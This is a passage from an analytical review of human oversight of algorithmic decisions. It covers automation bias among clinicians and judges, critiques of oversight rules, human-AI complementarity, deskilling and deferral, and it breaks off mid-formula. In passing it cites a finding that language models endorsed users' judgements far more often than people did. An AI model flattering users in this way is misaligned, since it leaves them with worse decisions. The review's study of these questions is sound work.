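The problem also occurs with real patients. *Black Box Warning* reports a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of these cases, and 10 per cent of the patients received drugs they didn't need. The clinicians still did far better than most of Dratsch's radiologists.

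Large language models might worsen automation bias because they state wrong answers fluently and confidently. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* does report a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias while using an advanced language model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in ordinary practice. Researchers compared the clinical notes of specialists who received a chatbot's report on a patient with the notes of specialists who did not, and a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's text, but the test doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was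 wrong.

Reviewers can also perform well overall even when automation bias accounts for a large share of their errors. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Each clinician diagnosed the same 200 scans with and without AI assistance, at least two weeks apart. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with assistance, and Bauer treats this as a failure of the alertness that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act expects of overseers. But the clinicians made few errors in total. For every 1,000 assisted diagnoses, the AI was wrong about 91 times. Clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in 61 of those cases, and they went wrong in only 6 of the cases that the AI had right.

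| Per 1,000 decisions | Wrong before review | Corrected | Newly wrong | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits reviewer | 50 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| The same reviewer, overturning only 10 correct suspensions | 50 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| The knee MRI clinicians | 91 | 61 | 6 | 36 |

The clinicians did very well as reviewers of the AI. They had the scan, the patient's history, a confidence figure for each AI diagnosis, and a briefing that included examples of the AI's mistakes. The laboratory setting, with no patients waiting, probably helped too. Even so, the AI's advice led them to abandon a correct diagnosis in 132 of 8,000 readings. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that it had misled them, so an organisation can't detect automation bias by asking its reviewers.

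### Rejecting a right one

Green and Chen (2019) asked lay participants to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, that participants who saw the algorithm's predictions did better than those who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Their departures from its predictions must therefore have reduced accuracy overall, as in the benefits example. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

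Judges differ from online volunteers. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai and colleagues, describes a field trial with a judge deciding on release before trial. In randomly selected cases, the judge received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that rates the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, across 1,891 cases, the court followed the recommendation about 70 per cent of the time when it was available, but the rates of wrongful detention and wrongful release did not differ significantly from those in the control group.

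It was reasonable to ignore some of the tool's recommendations, as happened with the other 30 per cent. A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the recommendations, if applied alone, would have misclassified more defendants than the unaided decisions did, and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily often.

Elsewhere, overrides did more damage. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to risk scores, reports that after Kentucky introduced a pretrial tool to reform bail, judges ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. As a result, racial disparities grew and total releases didn't rise. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. But Virginia's tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges prevented much of this by systematically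 departing from it. An overall error count would have hidden both the harm to Black defendants and the protection of young ones, so reviewers' corrections and new mistakes have to be counted separately for each group.

Angelova and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, compared 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult, details that the researchers had to collect from case reports. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct on release. Both groups had information that the tool lacked, but only the better judges could tell which of it was relevant.

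Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show no sign of relying too much on risk scores, and that the scores' influence in Virginia declined over time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing cadets at the US military academy with the general public. It also found that both groups discounted correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The groups accepted incorrect advice at rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent. The experiment could detect only errors of commission, so it didn't measure how often people miss problems because a system hasn't flagged them.

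Studies of doctors and studies of judges often measure different things, so their results don't by themselves show that doctors defer and judges resist. Researchers who study doctors usually plant wrong advice and count how often doctors follow it. Researchers who study judges often can't tell which advice was wrong, since nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released, so they count how often judges depart from the advice. A profession that followed wrong advice as often as it departed from advice could look credulous in the first kind of study and stubborn in the second.

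Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people choose overrides badly because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the machine's advice least when they would benefit from it most. He concludes that decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to defer to the AI. This works if the AI is better than the reviewer in the difficult cases. On Ben-Michael's figures, a court that had committed to following the Public Safety Assessment would have made more mistakes than it actually did, so someone would still have to check the tool before a court made that commitment.

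### What the Allegheny screeners had

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected child abuse and neglect to investigate. A program shows them a risk score for each report. A technical fault made some of these scores wrong, giving researchers a rare chance to study how reviewers respond to real errors on the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) later found that the workers' discretion made a racial disparity smaller than it would have been if the county had simply followed the scores.

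The screeners had heard the call, which gave them information that many reviewers lack. The score used administrative records about the family, not the caller's account of what had happened to the child. Screeners could also look up many of those records themselves, so they could form their own opinion of a case without the score and then compare the two. The benefits official who signs suspensions based on the score alone can't make that comparison.

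The Allegheny workers also knew what the evidence meant. The judges who were swayed by out-of-state addresses had extra information too, but it made their decisions worse. The Allegheny workers screened calls every day, and the county treated their judgement as part of the process, although the county sometimes required a second signature.

The Allegheny result may still overstate how well human reviewers catch mistakes. Faulty data can produce a score that looks absurd beside the family's records. When a model works as designed but misjudges an unusual family, the score may not look wrong, and the screeners' success with the faulty scores doesn't show that they would catch those cases.

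### Green's case against oversight rules

Governments usually require human oversight without asking for evidence of this kind. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that prescribe it: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about criminal risk scores and the Allegheny tool. He found that they take three approaches, and he objects to each:

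- Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything, and in the most controversial uses a person already makes the final decision.
- Some insist that staff keep their discretion. Green replies that people are bad at telling good outputs from bad ones, so their overrides usually make decisions worse.
- Some demand "meaningful" oversight, in which reviewers can override the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green notes that none of these documents define the term. Judges can already override, explanations can increase people's trust in wrong outputs, and risk scores lead people to give risk more weight than they otherwise would.

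Green goes on to argue that ineffective rules are worse than no rules, because they lead people to accept flawed systems. Officials and the public stop worrying about a tool once they hear that a person will check it, so agencies adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected. The rules also shift accountability from the managers who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The court required warnings about the score's weaknesses and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may only confirm what a judge would have decided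 anyway. To improve sentencing, the score has to change some sentences, and then the court needs reason to believe that judges will know when to follow it.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify in writing why it suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves the decisions of the staff who use it. The agency would publish this justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. If a tool needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Green does not want to ban algorithms from government or let them decide without human reviewers.

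Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is stronger than the current evidence supports. The knee MRI clinicians and the Allegheny screeners caught errors, some judges outperform the algorithm, and the judges in the randomised trial made no more mistakes with the scores than without them. But his proposal doesn't depend on that claim. Review works in some places and fails in others, and nobody can tell which by reading a policy. That is reason enough to ask for evidence from the place where an agency plans to use review.

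The evidence would be hard to collect in some fields. A court can't release everyone to find out which detentions were mistaken. A benefits agency could collect it more easily by thoroughly reinvestigating a random sample of the suspensions its reviewers upheld and another of those they reversed. It could then estimate how many of the system's mistakes the reviewers corrected and how many new ones they made.

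Where Green places the burden of proof is also a problem. While an agency collects evidence and waits for approval, its staff keep deciding cases by the old method, which never had to pass such a test. The people who reviewed Michigan's fraud findings, for example, were often wrong too. A fair test would apply the same standard to the existing process.

### Better conditions for reviewers

Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which adapts research on human over-reliance to AI systems that audit software, cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The method also gives the agency a record of the reviewer's independent view. But it can't help when the person and the machine make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study of pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. An AI figure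 that matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate made the pathologist more confident in the error. Unexpectedly, time pressure weakened this effect. Judging first also takes longer, since the reviewer has to do the whole task instead of only checking the machine's answer.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce reviewers' over-reliance on a system when checking its output is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch, and can otherwise increase it. In an experiment described in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, physicians given wrong AI advice were right 23.6 per cent of the time when the AI highlighted part of the image and 26.1 per cent when it showed similar past cases. Physicians who saw highlighted images also trusted the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right. Explanations appeal to lawmakers because they seem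 to give reviewers something to check, but a highlighted patch shows which part of the image the software used, not whether its conclusion was right. For a fraud score, an explanation such as "two employers reported £1,400 in March" might help, because a caseworker can phone both employers.

Another approach is to withhold outputs that are likely to mislead. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, used a second model to withhold selected predictions and found that this can improve the performance of people working with AI. In the knee MRI study, clinicians did worse with the AI's diagnosis than without it when its output fell in the middle range, where it was least certain. The researchers estimated that withholding diagnoses in the misleading range would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 per cent, but they calculated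 this from existing readings and did not test it on clinicians.

An agency could also plant errors to test its reviewers, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A benefits agency could add invented files containing known mistakes to the week's suspensions and count how many its reviewers catch. It would also need to add invented files with correct suspensions, since a reviewer who reverses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Planted errors have to be about as rare as real ones, or reviewers will be more alert during the test than in their normal work. They measure the quality of review and may keep reviewers alert, but they don't give reviewers any information they lack.

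Expertise in the subject helps more than warnings about the machine. Green cites research showing that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the output. But the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, doctors further along in their training were also much less susceptible, although only 20 residents took part. This is a problem for organisations that hope software will let them hire less experienced staff.

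Reviewers also need enough time and work they can do attentively for months. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to get wrong.

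In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers added a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share cases with fellow tutors, and both made the work better. But the tutors still doubted, with good reason, that their corrections mattered. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, a problem that a better interface could not fix. The group was small and no student's benefits or liberty depended on its work, but a caseworker who never learns what happened after she reversed a decision is in the same position.

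A caseworker also needs to be safe when she disagrees with the software. If she follows a wrong score, she can say that the system recommended it, but she has no such defence if she overrides a correct one. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asks that reviewers be informed and independent. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) therefore adds that they must have permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available.

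Accountability can make reviewers more or less likely to catch a system's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce the bias. But if managers investigate only the overrides that go wrong, caseworkers will learn to agree with the score. Managers could avoid this by examining a sample of both agreements and overrides. A quota of overrides would be a mistake, because a reviewer could meet it by reversing correct suspensions.

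Much of this is beyond an individual reviewer's control, so some researchers look to the institution. Laux (2024), as summarised by Crick, argues that oversight depends on the competence, information, incentives and capacity that an organisation provides, and that the organisation should not simply trust its overseers to do well. Managers therefore have a reason to test their reviewers regularly, much as they test the software.

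Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, places more weight on the working relationships that professionals who use a system have with one another, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. She worries that a confident score will discourage professionals from asking a colleague. Language models may add to the problem. In a study she cites, they endorsed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did. Her theory draws on research into how professional expertise develops, and she has not measured whether closer relationships lead to fewer wrong decisions. The theory still suggests that caseworkers could discuss doubtful suspensions with one another, and that developers could study the suspensions that caseworkers reversed. When a claimant wins an appeal, the agency could also tell the caseworker who signed the suspension, because she would otherwise never learn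 that she had been wrong.

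## When do people and machines decide better together than apart?

A reviewer improves on the software if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. But the agency could also have let her decide every case without it, so the two together have to outperform whichever is better alone. This standard, called complementarity, is demanding. Suppose a caseworker is right in 80 per cent of cases by herself, uses software that is right in 90 per cent, and ends up right in 87 per cent. The software has made her decisions much better, which researchers call augmentation, but claimants would have received fewer wrong decisions if the agency had used the software alone.

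### The most a pair can achieve

If the caseworker and the software separately judge whether each claim is fraudulent, and someone who always knows which of them to believe picks the final answer, that answer is wrong only when both are wrong. The best possible accuracy is therefore 100 per cent minus the share of claims that both get wrong, which depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

| Per 100 claims | Both right | Only the caseworker right | Only the software right | Both wrong | Best possible accuracy |
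|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 98% |
| She makes every error the software makes | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| They never err on the same claim | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

If their errors are independent, the caseworker is wrong on 20 per cent of claims whether or not the software is right, so she is also wrong on 2 of the 10 claims it gets wrong. If she instead makes all 10 of the software's mistakes and 10 more of her own, then choosing the correct answer whenever either of them has it is no more accurate than using the software alone.

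Her average skill affects this limit much less. If the agency replaced her with a colleague who was right 88 per cent of the time but shared all the software's errors, the limit would still be 90 per cent. A colleague who was right only 60 per cent of the time, but whose errors were independent of the software's, would raise it to 96 per cent.

Real selectors are far from perfect. In the first row of the table, the caseworker and the software disagree about 26 claims, and the software is right about 18 of them. Always siding with the software gives 90 per cent accuracy. A selector who accepts 5 of the caseworker's 8 correct answers but also 6 of her 18 wrong ones gets 89 per cent. The weaker colleague would disagree with the software about 42 claims and be right about only 6, so her correct answers would be even harder to pick out.

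People and machines make different errors mainly because they have different information or different abilities. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) shows mathematically that a pair can do better than either member if the difference between their error rates varies enough from one kind of case to another, even if both make more errors on the same kind. For example, a caseworker's error rate might rise from 15 per cent for other claimants to 25 per cent for the self-employed, while the software's rises from 2 to 40 per cent. The agency would then make fewer errors by using her judgement for the self-employed and the software's for everyone else.

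Researchers can look for such groups in existing data. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) describes a method for finding patients for whom radiologists' opinions are likely to add something to an algorithm's prediction. The researchers tried it with eight algorithms that were about as accurate as expert radiologists, all from a public competition in reading chest X-rays. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so doctors who also know the patient's history might add more.

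### Judging beside the machine or through it

A person and a machine have the most to gain from deciding together when they make different errors. It therefore matters whether the person judges alongside the machine, which Baum and Laux call complementary intelligence, or through it, which they call hybrid intelligence. A judge who reads a risk score and then weighs it against the case file and her own legal reasoning is an example of the first. An example of the second is a surgeon whose display overlays tissue boundaries and risk zones on the patient's body, letting her see things she otherwise couldn't.

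An overseer's judgement is independent of a system if she could, in principle, have formed it without the system. This independence is often a matter of degree, and it can change over time. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, her sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system's predictions, and she relies on that sense even when she overrides an alert.

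Complementary intelligence doesn't guarantee complementarity, despite the similar names. Two separate judgements can combine badly, while the surgeon and her display may do better together than either could alone. But hybrid intelligence makes the person a weaker check on the machine, because the surgeon sees the edge of a tumour where the display draws it, even if the display is wrong.

The table above shows how much this could reduce the accuracy the pair can achieve. Suppose the caseworker learns to assess claims the way the software does and comes to make exactly the same errors. Her own accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent, which her manager would record as an improvement, but the best the pair can achieve falls from 98 to 90 per cent.

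### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is a meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Of 5,126 papers found in three databases, 74 qualified, and these described 106 experiments with 370 results.

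Hedges' g allows comparison across tasks with different scoring systems by expressing the difference between two average performances in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
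|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 results and might be zero, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that creating something, such as a picture or a document, usually takes both an idea and a lot of routine work, so the person and the machine can each do part of it. In most of the decision experiments, each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers. Most decisions about people, such as whether to suspend a benefit or grant bail, are choices between set options, so the less encouraging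 result for decision tasks is the relevant one.

One team ran three tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

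Part of the explanation may simply be that the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. A skilled person can do as well as she would alone by ignoring weak advice, but a less skilled person has to give up many of her own answers just to do as well as the machine.

These experiments mostly tested systems older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covers 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 54 of the experiments also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outliers removed.

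The newer analysis also links better results to giving people and AI different parts of a task, a question on which the 2024 analysis had only three experiments. Other features of the studies that divided tasks this way may explain the link, and the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. The AI agents could also have made mistakes that human checks of 30 papers at each stage missed. Even so, the shortfall appeared in two sets of studies that barely overlap, so older software is unlikely to be the only cause.

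### When to switch and when to hold firm

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly what a pair has to do to beat both of its members. Assume that the person never changes an answer on which she and the machine already agree. Two things must then be true of their disagreements:

- When she keeps her own answer, the machine is wrong more often than right.
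- When she switches to the machine's answer, she was wrong more often than right.

When a person and a machine disagree, the person can keep their own answer or switch to the machine's. The pair makes more correct decisions than the machine alone if the person rightly keeps their answer more often than they wrongly keep it, and more than the person alone if they rightly switch more often than they wrongly switch. If people sometimes overturn answers on which both agree, both comparisons must also count the correct decisions gained and lost that way.

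The researchers applied this to data from seven medical studies. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. Two of the studies show how much the result depends on the cases where the clinicians and AI disagreed. (The knee study here is separate from the earlier one with 40 clinicians.) The figures below are calculated from the researchers' counts.

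| Per 100 diagnoses | Knee MRI | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians right alone | 76 | 79 |
| AI right alone | 80 | 78 |
| Right together | 77 | 88 |
| Right with perfect selection | 95 | 95 |
| Clinician rightly kept her own answer | 13 | 16 |
| Clinician wrongly kept her own answer | 15 | 3 |
| Clinician rightly switched | 3 | 13 |
| Clinician wrongly switched | 1 | 2 |

Both groups could have reached 95 per cent, because clinician and AI were rarely wrong about the same patient. The radiologists reading knee scans failed because they usually rejected the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong, whereas the orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays usually accepted it in such cases. The spinal study was small, and the knee study used a simulated AI, so the comparison shows how a clinician and an AI can succeed or fail together, but not how often they do.

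In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap" and warn that people who rely too heavily on a strong system stop correcting it. But by their counts, clinicians in each study wrongly kept their own answer more than five times as often as they wrongly gave it up. This suggests that the clinicians needed to trust the AI more, or at least to trust it in the right cases.

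Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's may have made it harder to abandon. If so, this is a drawback of having reviewers record their own judgement first, which otherwise helps against automation bias. It can't be the whole explanation, because the orthopaedists followed the same procedure and switched readily.

### How radiologists misused a good prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray. The researchers judged each reading against the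 combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the diseases have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet its predictions didn't improve their average performance, while the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's predictions. Very confident predictions improved their readings, and uncertain ones made them worse. The predictions also helped when the radiologists were unsure of their own judgement and did harm when they were confident in it.

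Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which reduced the benefit but could not by itself have made their readings worse. They also treated the prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

A simplified case shows how the second error does harm. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia before any tests. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and raises her estimate to 70 per cent, and the AI also estimates 70 per cent. If the AI used separate evidence, such as a blood test, she should multiply the two odds of 7 to 3, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. If the AI relied entirely on the same shadow, its estimate adds nothing new and she should stay at 70. If she multiplies the odds anyway and her threshold for treatment is 80 per cent,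 she will treat this patient only because she counted the same shadow twice.

Given these errors, the researchers calculated that for most patients it would be best to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. They also found that many more patients would benefit from a radiologist with AI assistance if radiologists combined the two sources correctly. (How a system should pass cases to people is a question for the next section.)

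People and AI may decide better together when the AI's confidence figures distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In the experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every AI was right 66 per cent of the time, but some gave confidence figures that made this distinction better than others. People working with those AIs were more likely to do better than either could alone, and by a larger margin. The 2024 meta-analysis had found no significant effect from showing people the AI's confidence. Both results make sense if confidence figures help only when they are low for wrong answers.

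Radiologists at work may also behave differently from those in experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied real diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Radiologists' agreement with the AI changed over time, and some consistently agreed with it more than others did. This suggests that they used their own judgement, but it doesn't show whether patients got better diagnoses.

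### Physicians with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases. All of them could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. That estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2 to 30 points), but the physicians with access to GPT-4 didn't get the full benefit of it.

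The result was better when physicians had to decide what to do next. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial in which 92 practising physicians worked through five cases that required them to balance treatments, tests and risks. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, which is augmentation, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone, so the trial did not show complementarity.

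The 2026 results don't show a clear advantage for partnership either. In September, MedPage Today (2026) reported on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Physicians who used it on written rheumatology cases were faster but almost exactly as accurate as those who worked as usual. In a study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians at diagnostic reasoning, including in real emergency department cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises the study and recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them prospectively on patients. That is prudent, but after Goh's trial we can't assume that physicians will make good use of a good second opinion.

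The models in these studies worked from notes by someone who had already talked to the patient, examined her and written down what seemed important. The comparison with physicians leaves out this help. Outperforming physicians on written cases shows that a model can reason from the notes, but not that a hospital could do without the person who took them.

### What happens to skill

Complementarity is measured after the fact. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that current definitions don't specify how long it has to last when the cases or the people change. A person and a machine might do better together than either would alone this year, but worse in three years because the person has stopped practising.

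Automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job and takes away the practice that prepared them for it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI that points out possible growths, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. Among examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

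A fall of 6 percentage points within months, among experienced doctors, is worrying. But the study was observational. It compared different patients before and after, and it had no comparison centres that stayed without AI, so a change in workload or patients, rather than lost skill, could have caused part of the fall. The figure also covers only what doctors do without the AI, so it doesn't show that patients at these centres were worse off overall.

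Trainees may never acquire the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse after losing access to it than students who had never had it. Students are not professionals, but a trainee caseworker who has never investigated a claim without a score is in a similar position. The two large meta-analyses can't show how serious this problem is, because they compare task performance and don't track people's skills over the years.

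How much lost skill matters depends on the person's role. If she has to take over when the software fails, any decline matters directly. If she is there to improve the software's decisions, it matters even more whether her errors become similar to the software's. In the earlier example of the caseworker and the software with independent errors, if her accuracy fell from 80 to 70 per cent and her errors stayed independent, the limit for the pair would fall only from 98 to 97 per cent. If she came to share all the software's errors, the limit would fall to 90 per cent, even if her own accuracy had not declined.

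An agency could therefore have its caseworkers decide some claims each month without the software. This would keep them in practice and show how accurate they are and whether they still make different mistakes from the software. The drawback is that some claimants would get a decision made without the software's help.

### What remains as machines improve?

Suppose the software's accuracy rises to 99 per cent while the caseworker's stays at 80, with independent errors. Always choosing the correct answer when they disagree would now give 99.8 per cent accuracy. They would disagree on about 206 of every 1,000 claims, and she would be right on about 8 of those. To improve on the software, she would have to overrule it on more of those 8 claims than of the other 198. In an agency with a million claimants, 8 in 1,000 is 8,000 people, so the possible gain is still large, but a general feeling that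 something is wrong would not be enough to identify them.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. People in the model double-count information they share with the AI, as Agarwal's radiologists did. If little information overlaps, the pair does best until the AI has improved enough to do better alone. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes people worse and a stronger one helps them. If the overlap is large, assistance never helps, and the person alone does best until the AI alone does better. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving while people get no better at using it.

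People might get better at making decisions with machines. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) treats learning as a neglected way to improve joint decisions. Most experiments give people a short time with an unfamiliar system, so they may underestimate what a caseworker could learn in two years if someone told her which of her overrides had been right. Nobody has yet shown that such learning would be enough for people to keep up with the machines.

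The claim that people add accuracy by judging the same evidence again is therefore likely to weaken. There is better support for the claim that they add information the machine lacks. Agarwal's radiologists improved when they had the clinical history, which developers find hard to obtain for training because of logistics and privacy law. The Allegheny screeners had heard the caller, which gave them information the algorithm lacked. An agency can test this claim by checking whether decisions improve when caseworkers have information that only they can get.

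Even so, having useful information doesn't mean a person should make the final decision. The triage nurse whose patient whispered that the man beside her had broken her wrist could record this for the software, alert a doctor or act on it herself. The best choice depends on how well the software, the doctor and the nurse would each use the information, and on whether the patient agreed to have it recorded. Some private context will also stop being private as organisations connect their records. But if a claimant would tell something only to another person, a machine can take account of it only if there is a person for her to tell.

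Some argue that certain decisions need a human to be legitimate, whether or not this makes them more accurate. Experiments on accuracy cannot test this claim. Vaccaro and her colleagues accept that when legal, ethical or safety concerns rule out full automation, it makes sense to compare the person and machine together with the person alone. They also note that including a person may be worthwhile if it prevents rare but terrible errors, even if average accuracy falls.

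Accuracy experiments can still measure how much accuracy an agency gives up for legitimacy. At the agency where the software is right in 90 per cent of cases and the caseworker using it is right in 87 per cent, keeping her in charge means three more wrong decisions per hundred claims. Claimants might reasonably accept those extra errors to have a person decide, but they can't weigh that trade-off if the agency tells them she is there to catch the software's mistakes.

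## How much should a system decide on its own?

An agency with both caseworkers and software can decide task by task how much autonomy to give the software. It can let the software close claims whose records match, have it pass unclear claims to a caseworker, and keep it out of some decisions altogether. How much autonomy the agency can sensibly grant depends partly on how many cases its staff have time to read.

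### Twenty seconds or seven minutes

Suppose the agency handles 5,000 claims a day and has four reviewers who each work seven hours. If they review everything, they have about 20 seconds per claim, enough to read a name and a score. If the software passes them only 5 per cent of the claims, or 250 a day, a reviewer has nearly seven minutes for each and can open the file, compare two wage reports and phone an employer.

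Requiring a person to check every claim may therefore give claimants less human judgement than requiring a person to check one in twenty. But under the second rule nobody looks at the other 4,750 claims, so the agency has to choose the 250 well.

### When to pass a case on

Deferral means that the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Ideally, it does so when its own expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Expected loss is the harm that each possible mistake would do, multiplied by its probability. If all mistakes count equally, it is simply the probability of being wrong, and the system should defer when

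1 − p > e + c

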